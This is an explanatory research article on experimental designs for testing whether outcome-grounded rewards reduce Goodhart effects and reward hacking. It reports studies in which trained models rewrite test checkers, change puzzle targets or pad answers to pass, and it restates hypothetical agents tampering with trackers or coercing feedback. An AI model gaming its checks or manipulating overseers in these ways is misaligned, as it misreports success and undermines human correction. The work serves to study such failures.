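# How to test whether rewarding real outcomes reduces Goodhart's law effects in AI systems

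## Goodhart's law and the claim that outcome rewards resist it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working as a measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. His original claim, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, was narrower. He wrote that a pattern observed in statistics usually breaks down when people try to use it to control something.

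Goodhart's law matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems to maximise a score, and the score nearly always stands in for something harder to measure. A system that maximises the score hard enough can damage the thing the score was meant to track. One proposed remedy is to compute the score from what happens in the world after the system acts, instead of from a person's or another model's rating of the action. Some researchers expect these outcome-grounded rewards to resist Goodhart's law better, while others think they will fail in the same way as other measures. Experiments can in principle settle the disagreement, though the comparison is harder to set up than it looks.

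### The basic terms

Suppose someone buys a step tracker to get fitter. Fitness is the true utility, which is what matters, and the step count is the proxy reward, the visible score that stands in for it. The person's policy is the rule that determines what they do in each situation, such as taking the stairs or getting off the bus a stop early. For a while, taking more steps makes them fitter. Then they start walking on a sprained ankle to keep a streak alive, and their step count keeps rising while their fitness falls. Overoptimisation is this stage, in which the proxy still rises but true utility falls.

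The same terms apply in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The policy is the system, viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A reward is a number attached to an output, and training makes outputs with high rewards more probable. Nobody can write the true utility for a chat assistant as code, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then train the assistant using those predictions as the reward.

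The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. According to the survey, high scores go along with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation later pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where high scores come from superficial traits.

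*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows this in a small experiment that trained a legal reasoning model against a proxy built from surface features of legal writing. On 84 held-out items, the trained model was wordier than before, used more citations and jargon, and was always non-committal, but it was no more correct. The paper also proves that if the proxy scores only surface features and nothing penalises abstaining, the optimal policy is never to commit to an answer. The training therefore did not malfunction when it made the model non-committal, because that was the best way to score well.

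*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the process with a numerical toy example in which a system can give three outputs to a prompt. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the output's true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score unrelated to quality.

| Output | Probability before optimisation | True acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
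| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before any optimisation, this proxy reward looks good because its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88 across the system's ordinary outputs. Suppose the system then draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With one draw, expected acceptability is 0.74. It peaks at 0.84 with four draws, because the selection mostly eliminates B. By 50 draws, the rare output C has usually appeared and expected acceptability has fallen to 0.58. With still more draws, it approaches 0.4. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.55 to almost 0.64, so someone who tracked only the proxy would miss the decline.

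### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it. The pupil with the top exam mark is probably a good pupil who also had a lucky day.
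- *Extremal*: selection pushes into conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit stops being a guide to storm damage exactly when the storms get serious.
- *Causal*: somebody intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention does nothing for the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the marks and teaches nobody anything.
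- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own games the measure. In the standard (and possibly legendary) story, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional effect is unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal in the tail. In their simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Harder selection on that proxy still improves the goal on average, but by less than it improves the proxy. Outcome rewards are subject to the same effect. For example, a wristband's reading of resting heart rate contains noise, so a reward built from it will show a regressional effect even though it measures a real outcome. Any advantage of outcome rewards must therefore come from less noise or from weaker extremal, causal or adversarial effects.

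### Silver and Sutton's proposal

The best-known case for outcome rewards is the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Richard Sutton developed several of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert decides whether a piece of health advice or a proposed experiment is good before anyone has tried it. They argue that an agent trained this way can improve only so far, because it cannot discover a strategy that the human rater undervalues.

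They want "grounded rewards" instead, meaning signals that arise from the environment itself. A health assistant could earn reward from some combination of the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. A science agent with the goal of reducing global warming could earn it from measured carbon dioxide levels, and one looking for a stronger material from quantities such as tensile strength, as reported by a materials simulator. (The simulator is an awkward case. It is itself a model, and its output is a prediction of how a real sample would behave.)

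People can still supply the signal. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake tasted good, or that a headache has eased, as grounded because it describes a consequence. An expert who approves the cake recipe in advance is prejudging the result. Silver and Sutton therefore distinguish judgement before the consequences from measurement after them, whether the signal comes from a person or a machine.

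Silver and Sutton admit that one fixed signal would make a poor general-purpose assistant, so they add a mechanism for choosing among signals. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number as the reward. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps when the user asks to get fitter, or return exam results when the user asks for help with Spanish. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts the network over time. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the upper goal and the grounded signals as the lower one.

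Their safety argument rests on this adjustment. They suggest that an agent told to maximise paperclips need not consume the planet, because signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice somebody gaming the system, and they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

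The essay's case for grounded signals is mainly that human raters limit the agent's capability. Its case about bad incentives rests mainly on the correction loop, in which somebody keeps repairing the reward. If an experiment introduced grounded signals and the correction loop at once, a good result would not show which of them helped.

Wang and colleagues report that people often assume rewards from programmatic checks, such as unit tests for code, are robust against reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) builds an automated judge's scoring rules from records of which attempts had really succeeded. The paper credits this grounding for the judge's resistance to rewarding mere fluency, which a generic judge drifts into doing. This is encouraging, but it concerns the quality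 of the judge, and training a policy hard against that judge would be a much harder test. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It tunes the instructions and rules surrounding a language model in ALFWorld, a simulated household, using an exact check of whether the task was done. The surviving improvements were sensible habits, such as not repeating dead-end actions, and they carried over to new types of task. However, an exact check in a small simulated world is about the most favourable case for an outcome reward.

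### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, answered the essay in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes's central point is that a grounded signal is still a specification. If the reward is based on step counts, somebody has to decide what counts as a step, and a capable agent can satisfy that definition in ways nobody wanted. If steps are whatever a wearable tracker registers, the agent can take the tracker off the user and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward is a Spanish exam result in five years, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force the human to give good feedback.

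Byrnes does not think the two-level scheme avoids this problem. He pictures it as a system that picks coefficients for 100 real-world inputs, though he warns that he may have misread a vague description. If every setting of the coefficients leads a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, a clever method for choosing among the settings won't help. He also doesn't expect trial-and-error fixes to keep working. He grants that they work today, as when a boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect points and the programmers change the reward and train again. But he argues that an agent good enough at planning would treat the programmers' intervention as another obstacle to plan around.

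This seems right as an argument against the idea that grounding solves the problem, because any measure used as a reward needs a definition, and each of Byrnes's examples is a way to exploit that definition.

The paint shaker earns a high reward because the reward is the tracker's count, and this stays true however much the system interacts with the real world. Byrnes's argument is weaker against the claim that outcome rewards resist Goodhart's law better than reward models do. He shows that bad ways of scoring well exist, but not how much optimisation a system needs to find them. Reward models also have bad optima, some of them much easier to reach. A chat assistant can flatter its rater by changing a few words, whereas gaining control of the tracker requires a body or someone's help. Nearly all his examples are also causal or adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, which leaves open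 whether outcome rewards handle noise better or stay reliable over a wider range.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related formal argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, and it has the same limit as the objection. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes produces catastrophic results unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The theorem also covers rewards learned from human choices between outcomes, so it does not favour opinion over measurement. They contrast such rewards with objectives that evaluate the agent's actions directly, which is similar to the argument for rewarding process instead of results. They also find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes, so the amount of optimisation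 matters as well as the choice of reward.

### The claim in testable form

Wang and colleagues disagree most directly with the claim. They argue that "the core instability is not the specific reward source", because every evaluator compresses a rich objective into a simpler score. For example, a check on final answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. If they are right, changing the reward source should change which failures appear without making the system more resistant overall.

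A test at a single level of optimisation would not settle whether outcome rewards resist Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind (2020) pointed out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a flawed reward can look sound while the optimiser is weak. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict the point at which a reward will fail. An experimenter therefore has to increase optimisation in steps and measure true utility at each one.

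The comparison also needs a matched-accuracy control, because an outcome reward that agreed more closely with true utility from the start would probably do better for that reason alone. Equally accurate rewards can still lead to different results when optimised, as the three outputs in the table show. Suppose a different reward gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0 and C a score of −3.25. Its correlation with true acceptability is again 0.88, and it is again badly wrong about C, but this time the score is too low. Maximising it produces A every time, with an acceptability of 0.9, where the original proxy ended at 0.4. Accuracy on ordinary outputs is a weak guide to what happens under optimisation pressure, because the result depends so much on whether the reward scores rare outputs too high or too low. An experiment therefore has to test whether grounding a reward in outcomes makes the overly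 high scores rarer or harder to reach, so that true utility holds up better as pressure rises than it does under an equally accurate proxy built from opinion.

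## Turning "outcome-grounded" and "proxy" into experimental conditions

A fair test needs two rewards that differ in grounding and little else. This is hard because grounding is several properties that usually change together. Suppose a language model writes assembly instructions for a flat-pack bookshelf. The true utility is the percentage of buyers who end up with a sound shelf, which an engineer estimates by inspecting a sample of finished shelves. We could base the reward on a person's rating of the instructions or on whether the finished shelf holds 20 kilograms for a minute. The load test is more grounded, but it differs from the rating in at least five ways.

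### Five properties of grounding

The rating assesses the written instructions, while the load test measures the shelf itself. They also happen at different times, but an experiment can vary the timing separately. The same person could rate the same instructions before starting work or after living with the shelf for a month. Silver and Sutton would count only the later rating as grounded.

The choice of evaluator is also a separate matter, because a language model's verdict can be grounded in real outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events using only articles published before a cutoff date. A different language model then read later articles and decided whether each event had happened, so the reward depended on events that took place after the forecast. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the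 forecaster had assigned to the actual result, which penalized a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one.

Rewards also differ in whether the policy can influence the reading. In the forecasting experiment it had little chance to, because the forecasts didn't affect the events and the evaluator never saw the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues argue that the evaluator's errors therefore only add noise, which is true of random errors. But if the evaluator too often marked unclear events as not having happened, the forecaster could still get more reward by lowering its probabilities for such events. The bookshelf system could influence the reading much more. For example, it could add a step in which the builder pushes the shelf against a wall before loading it, and more shelves would pass without being any sturdier.

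Finally, a reward covers only part of true utility. The load test does not check for sharp edges or whether the shelf topples when a child climbs it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates coverage from the choice of evaluator. It trained models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks. Using a stronger model as the checker reduced the decline in the overall quality of medical answers from 2.26 points to 0.95. Some decline remained because the rubrics rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised padding, irrelevance and factual errors, and a better evaluator cannot check criteria that are missing from the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers finer control, with a testbed in which experimenters inject chosen biases into the judge and observe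 which ones lead to hacking during training.

### Ordering the common rewards

The table orders common rewards roughly by how directly they depend on what happens after the system acts. The first three are given before any consequences occur and the rest afterward, although one of those relies on simulated consequences.

| Reward | Computed from | Evaluator | How the policy could influence it | What it tends to miss |
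| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | The output | A person | Flattery or a confident tone | Consequences that are hard to foresee |
| Learned reward model | The output | A network fitted to past ratings | Outputs unlike those in the ratings | The same, plus the quality of rare outputs |
| Rubric or model judge | The output and a list of criteria | A language model | Wording that fits the criteria | Anything not on the list |
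| Visible tests | A run of the output | A program | Answers written for the known cases | Untested cases |
| Stronger tests | More runs, some of them hidden | A program | Interference with the test program | Fewer untested cases |
| Simulated consequences | A model's prediction of what would follow | A person, model or program | Outputs that the simulator handles badly | Whatever the simulator leaves out |
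| Realised consequences | Events after the action | An instrument, record or person | Tampering, or effects on the reading alone | Effects that nobody measured |
| True utility | Everything the experimenter cares about | The fullest inspection available | Only flaws in the inspection | Nothing, ideally |

One way to use simulated consequences is to show an evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do in *RLHS*.

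Coverage does not follow this order. An experienced carpenter who reads the instructions may consider stability, finish and safety, while the load test measures only strength. Software tests have the same weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that unit tests are inherently incomplete, and that automatic rewards for mathematics sometimes misread the final answer. So one reward can be more grounded than another in its timing but have worse coverage. An experiment that replaces ratings with tests changes nearly every column of the table at once, so a good result would show only that the changes worked in combination.

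### What else changes with the reward

Switching from ratings to outcomes also tends to change things unrelated to grounding, such as the amount of data. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained scorers on pairwise comparisons of simulated robot behaviour, then let a robot arm choose its movements by searching for high scores. On a drawer-opening task, the policy that the search started from had a true return of 898. Hard search lowered this to 504 with a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, but raised it to 948 with one trained on 2,000. Both scorers learned from the same kind of label, and the number of labels alone determined whether optimisation helped or hurt.

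The experimental conditions therefore need equal numbers of evaluated outputs. But if one load test costs as much as 50 ratings, conditions with equal numbers will have very different budgets. Equal numbers are better for testing whether grounding itself helps, while a developer deciding how to spend money would want equal budgets.

Outcomes can also be noisier than ratings. Whether a shelf holds depends partly on who built it, so the experimenter should have several people build from the same instructions and measure how much the results vary. Repeated ratings of the same text measure the noise in the rating arm. Averaging more measurements in the noisier arm can then bring the two noise levels closer together.

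Delay is easy to remove in some tasks. Turtel and colleagues trained a forecaster on events that had already happened and hid the later news from it, so the reward was available immediately even though the events had taken days or weeks to resolve. This works because the forecasts could not change the events. In the bookshelf task, someone has to build a new shelf to test each new version of the instructions, so the experimenter would instead have to hold back the ratings for as long as the load tests take.

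Outcome rewards are also often sparse, with a single pass or fail after many steps. Shang and colleagues showed that this can change what a model learns even when grounding stays fixed. They trained a small language model to write responses that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb, and a program checked both. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. If one constraint was initially much easier for the model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. If the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. An experimenter comparing ratings on a five-point scale with a pass-or-fail load test could mistake an effect of partial credit for an effect of grounding. Converting the ratings to pass or fail would remove the partial credit.

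The last confound is initial agreement with true utility. It is the hardest to remove, and it needs an arm of its own.

### A design with four arms

All four arms start from the same language model and use the same prompts, training algorithm and number of steps. Only the reward differs:

- A, immediate rating: people read the instructions and rate them.
- B, measured outcome: someone builds the shelf and loads it with 20 kilograms.
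- C, improved rating: people still rate only the text, but the experimenter trains them and averages more of their ratings until they agree with the engineer's inspections as often as the load test does.
- D, true utility: the reward is the engineer's inspection itself.

Arm C is the matched-accuracy control. Arm D is an exception to the rule against training on true utility, and serves only as a ceiling for the other three arms. The numbers below are invented. Agreement is the percentage of instruction pairs that a reward ranks in the same order as true utility, and the other columns give the percentage of sound shelves.

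| Arm | Initial agreement | No optimisation | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, immediate rating | 70% | 50 | 56 | 55 | 44 |
| B, measured outcome | 82% | 50 | 62 | 66 | 63 |
| C, improved rating | 82% | 50 | 62 | 63 | 53 |
| D, true utility | 100% | 50 | 66 | 74 | 80 |

Under heavy optimisation, the load test (B) beats the ordinary rating (A) by 19 points. Some of that gap may come from accuracy, because the load test was also the more accurate reward before training began. The improved rating (C) is as accurate as the load test was at the start, but it isn't grounded in outcomes, and it beats the ordinary rating by 9 points. The remaining 10 points, B minus C, are the estimated effect of grounding, while B minus A combines both effects. If the improved rating had also reached 63, the whole advantage would have come from accuracy, and a developer could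 have achieved it by hiring better raters.

The size of this estimate depends on the optimisation pressure. Under light optimisation, B minus C is zero, so an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that grounding has no effect.

Arm D shows how much of a decline comes from the optimiser itself. Bakshi and Bose ran such an arm, in which the planner searched using the true reward. On a simulated hopping robot, harder search reduced the true return from 468 to 356 with the learned scorer. Without the true-reward arm, all of that decline would have looked like Goodhart's law, but harder search also reduced the return from 575 to 396 in that arm. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and in most of the hard-search runs the robot fell over before the episode ended.

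*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) divides the true gain from training on the proxy by the ceiling, which is the true gain from training on the true reward with the same settings. In the invented table, under heavy optimisation, this ratio is 0.43 (13/30) for the load test, 0.10 for the improved rating and −0.20 for the ordinary rating.

The ceiling may not hold early in training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models and against the true reward, which a large reward model supplied. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the proxies raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, though the proxies levelled off sooner with longer training. This can happen because training is slow when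 a reward gives the policy's likely outputs similar scores, even if it ranks them perfectly, and a proxy may separate them more widely. The experimenter should therefore compare the other arms with D only after D's own curve has flattened. The problem does not arise in best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, because only the ranking matters there.

B minus C still measures the effect of several properties at once, since the load test and the improved rating differ in their object, timing, evaluator, coverage and openness to influence. Extra arms can help separate these properties. For example, in one extra arm, the raters from arm C could see a photograph of the loaded shelf before rating. This would change the object and timing of the rating but keep the same evaluators. The photograph would probably make the ratings more accurate, so the experimenter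 would have to match the accuracy again.

### How to match accuracy

Two rewards with the same correlation can lead to opposite results, as in the earlier three-output example. Pairwise agreement is a better measure to match because it depends only on ranking, as selection does, but it can also mislead. Suppose four sets of instructions have true utilities of 90, 40, 30 and 20. One reward swaps the top two and another swaps the bottom two. Each ranks five of the six pairs correctly, yet picking the highest-scoring instructions loses 50 points with the first reward and nothing with the second. The experimenter should therefore also match the rewards on this loss, called the selection error.

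Wen and colleagues tested how well a proxy's agreement with the true reward predicts the outcome of optimisation. They trained ten reward models after randomly flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and proxies of similar accuracy often led to quite different outcomes. The most informative comparisons were between excellent and middling answers for reinforcement learning, and between middling and poor answers for best-of-n. A match intended for heavy training should therefore include many pairs near the top of the quality range.

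A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which outputs it ranks. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, one reward model ranked 76% of pairs correctly on a standard dataset but only 59% on outputs from the policy they were about to train. Another scored 63% on the dataset and 66% on the policy's outputs. An experimenter who relied on the dataset would have matched the wrong models. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the policy's own outputs, so the size of the problem varies. Measuring agreement on fresh outputs from the starting policy is still safer, because optimisation starts from that policy.

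Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by ignoring a ranking mistake if the worse output still scores below the policy's average reward, because training generally makes such outputs less likely anyway. Across 13 reward models, their measure usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. No single number seems good enough to match on, so the experimenter can match pairwise agreement, selection error and the spread of rewards together, and report any remaining differences.

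Ties need particular care. In Bakshi and Bose's study, one of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer-opening attempts and could not choose in 55 of them. The choices on the other pairs agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time, but when the robot searched hard against a scorer trained on these labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. A scorer trained on the true order of all 300 pairs opened it in 6 runs out of 10, while one trained on the true order of only the decided pairs never did, so the order of the close pairs was necessary for success. A measured outcome may well separate outputs that look identical to a rater, so a match that leaves out the rater's ties would overstate the accuracy of arm C.

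Adding random errors to the load test, for instance by replacing some of its results with coin flips, would be cheaper than improving the ratings, but it would make the outcome arm look more robust than it is. A policy cannot learn to exploit random errors the way it can learn to exploit what raters wrongly like.

### Judging rubrics checked against real outcomes

One way to build an improved rating is to fit its criteria to recorded outcomes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* does this for customer-service agents in simulated shops and airlines. A program determines whether the agent succeeded by comparing the final state of the company's database with the correct state. The judge, a language model, reads only a rubric and a transcript of the conversation and the agent's actions, so it never sees this check.

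The method starts from a generic rubric. The judge applies it to attempts with known results, and a language model rewrites the rubric after reading the attempts that the judge got wrong. After several rounds, the method freezes the version that agrees most often with the known results on a separate set of attempts.

The researchers then tried the frozen rubric on 62 new attempts, 52 of which had failed. The judge wrongly passed 9 of the failures with the generic rubric and 6 with the fitted one, a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. In one of the three corrected cases, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount and the agent had told the customer that the booking went through. These three corrections account for the whole rise in accuracy, from 73% to 77%. That rise was not statistically significant, so the evidence for fewer false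 passes is no stronger. With either rubric the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 real successes, and failing every attempt would have given an accuracy of 84%. On a second benchmark, a simulated online shop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

This study grounds the judge's criteria in real outcomes, but the reward still depends on the judge's reading of a transcript, so an agent could earn a pass by describing its work well. In the four-arm design, the fitted rubric would therefore belong in arm C, the generic rubric in arm A, and the database check in arm D. Arm B would need a partial measure of the outcome, such as whether the agent's tool calls returned errors.

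### Why a match may not last

A match describes the outputs that the starting policy produces, and optimisation moves the policy away from them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this precise. They take over a definition in which a proxy has correlation r with the true reward on the situations and actions that the starting policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ without limit. If the new policy does only things that the starting policy sometimes does, they prove that

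true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Here g is the gain in proxy reward, χ² measures how differently the new policy behaves from the starting one, and both the proxy and true gains are in standard deviations. The first term is the expected benefit if the agreement holds, and the second is the most that the disagreement could subtract from it. If r = 0.8, a modest change with g = 1 and χ² = 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38. A larger change with g = 1.5 and χ² = 9 allows a true loss of up to 0.36, even though the proxy reward rises.

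The formula doesn't depend on where the reward came from, so a load test and an improved rating with the same r, g and χ² have the same guarantee. If grounding helps, it must do so by keeping the proxy closer to true utility than this worst case on outputs that the starting policy rarely or never produces. The experimenter can check this by measuring agreement again at each level of optimisation, using the current policy's outputs.

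A few experiments have tracked something similar for ungrounded rewards. *Better Call Reward* followed the correlation between proxy and true reward through about 15,000 reward calculations. The correlation stayed near zero while the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 and the true reward stayed flat. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The training judge's score kept rising while the stronger judge's score peaked and then fell, by 22 points on one benchmark. The paper argues that a biased judge would only shift the curve by a constant, not bend it. This is persuasive if the bias is fixed, but a bias towards long answers would grow if training made the answers longer.

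Agreement can also be poor from the first step of optimisation if the optimiser proposes outputs unlike the ones used for matching. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, the scorer trained on 500 comparisons ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with true return was 0.07 on the planner's proposals. For the hopping robot, the correlation was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals. Matching on held-out data would have favoured the drawer scorer, even though it was bad at ranking the movements the robot was about to choose between.

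## Building a true utility that the system never sees

An experimenter has to keep the measurement of true utility out of training, because otherwise it becomes part of the target and stops being an independent check. Measuring true utility repeatedly also takes a lot of work. In the bookshelf example, an engineer would have to inspect new shelves for each arm at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model). Most researchers avoid this work by choosing tasks where true utility is easy to measure, but those tasks are somewhat less realistic.

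### Where a true utility can come from

In a simulated world, the experimenter can write true utility as a formula. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small puzzles played on a grid, gives each puzzle a visible reward and a separate performance score that the agent never observes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies the same idea to more realistic simulators, including one in which a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. According to Liu and colleagues, the proxy and true rewards in the traffic simulator share two of their three terms, and the third is speed in the proxy and commuting time in the true reward. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the proxy, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck. True reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380, whereas training on the true reward raised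 it to −930. Speed is a measured outcome, so the proxy was a grounded reward, but it failed because it covered too little.

Such a formula has no measurement error, but it can still mislead. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on the gridworld puzzles. One puzzle gives a high hidden score to agents that don't resist interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about the maximum because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it, so its score wasn't evidence of safe intentions.

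Nobody can write a formula for the quality of open-ended text, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a "gold" reward model to replace human raters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to mimic how reward models fail to capture human preferences fully. The gold model can score every output at every checkpoint, but the experiment then measures agreement with a network's preferences instead of people's. A panel of language models can also replace human raters.

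For code, the experimenter can show the policy some tests and keep the rest private. The tasks can then be real programming work, though a correct program may still fail the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution.

A few tasks allow an exact oracle, a program that always correctly determines whether an answer is right. Using an oracle removes nearly all doubt about the measurement, but it restricts the experiment to problems simple enough to have one.

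Later human judgement is the most realistic option and the slowest. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes that had passed automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and METR used their verdicts on human-written changes to correct for noise. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the study covered 296 AI-written contributions, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

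Human judgement can also be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on actual correctness. The imperfect reward caused a much larger rise in the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest small example of a hidden true utility. A model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives two short Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a function that checks the answer. The model has to return both files, so it can edit the problem and the checker as well as fill in the blank.

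Suppose the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57. One solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. The proxy reward is 1 if the checker the model returns accepts the answer it returns, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer reaches the original target using the original numbers. An output counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. On this puzzle, one trained model failed to find a solution and rewrote the checker so that it accepted anything. Another changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175.

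Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning on 4,000 puzzles. They rewarded the models only for passing the check and following the required format. Two models learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then trained those six models on worked examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini had written about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the visible check. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which the filter missed because it used only the proxy. These few hacks were enough to change the result for some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning, and their true reward fell as hacking spread. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the time. However, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models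 stayed below 20%.

In a further experiment with smaller models, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking started latest when 5% were hacks. An experiment that compares rewards therefore needs to use the same starting model in every arm, and the experimenter should check how much hacking that model has already learned.

The hacking also carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and counted the hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests. The rate rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Qwen3-8B reached 17%. On harder problems from LeetCode, the three models' rates ended between 10% and 14%. The models rewrote the checker less than before and often wrote programs that returned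 the expected answers to the visible tests but would fail on anything else. The HumanEval prompt closely resembled the training prompt, with two files to edit and a reward for passing, so this is evidence of transfer to new problems more than to new settings.

These figures are also less certain than the ones from the puzzles. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply contain a bug, so the researchers used a language model to decide which failures were hacks. The model's agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors in this classification probably don't account for the large increases, but they may account for the difference between 41% and 38%.

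Countdown-Code cannot test the claim about grounding by itself, because it has no arm with a reward based on opinion. An experimenter could add one in which a language model reads the two files and judges whether the puzzle is solved. But the result would depend on how much access the policy has. If it can edit the checker, the outcome reward is easy to hack. If it can edit only the answer, the proxy and true rewards almost coincide, so the outcome arm would almost certainly do at least as well as the opinion arm. The experimenter would need to vary the access and report the results for each level separately.

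### The legal-reasoning study

*Better Call Reward* trained the model Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no legal questions and used an answer key to measure true utility. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and it never affected training. The proxy combined the number of citations (weight 1), the amount of legal jargon (0.7) and the length of the response (0.3), each measured relative to the starting model's average.

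The true reward stayed roughly flat while the proxy climbed, which hid a large drop in accuracy. On 320 fresh questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2% because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. Wrong answers also fell, from 40% of responses to 3.7%, so the average true reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035.

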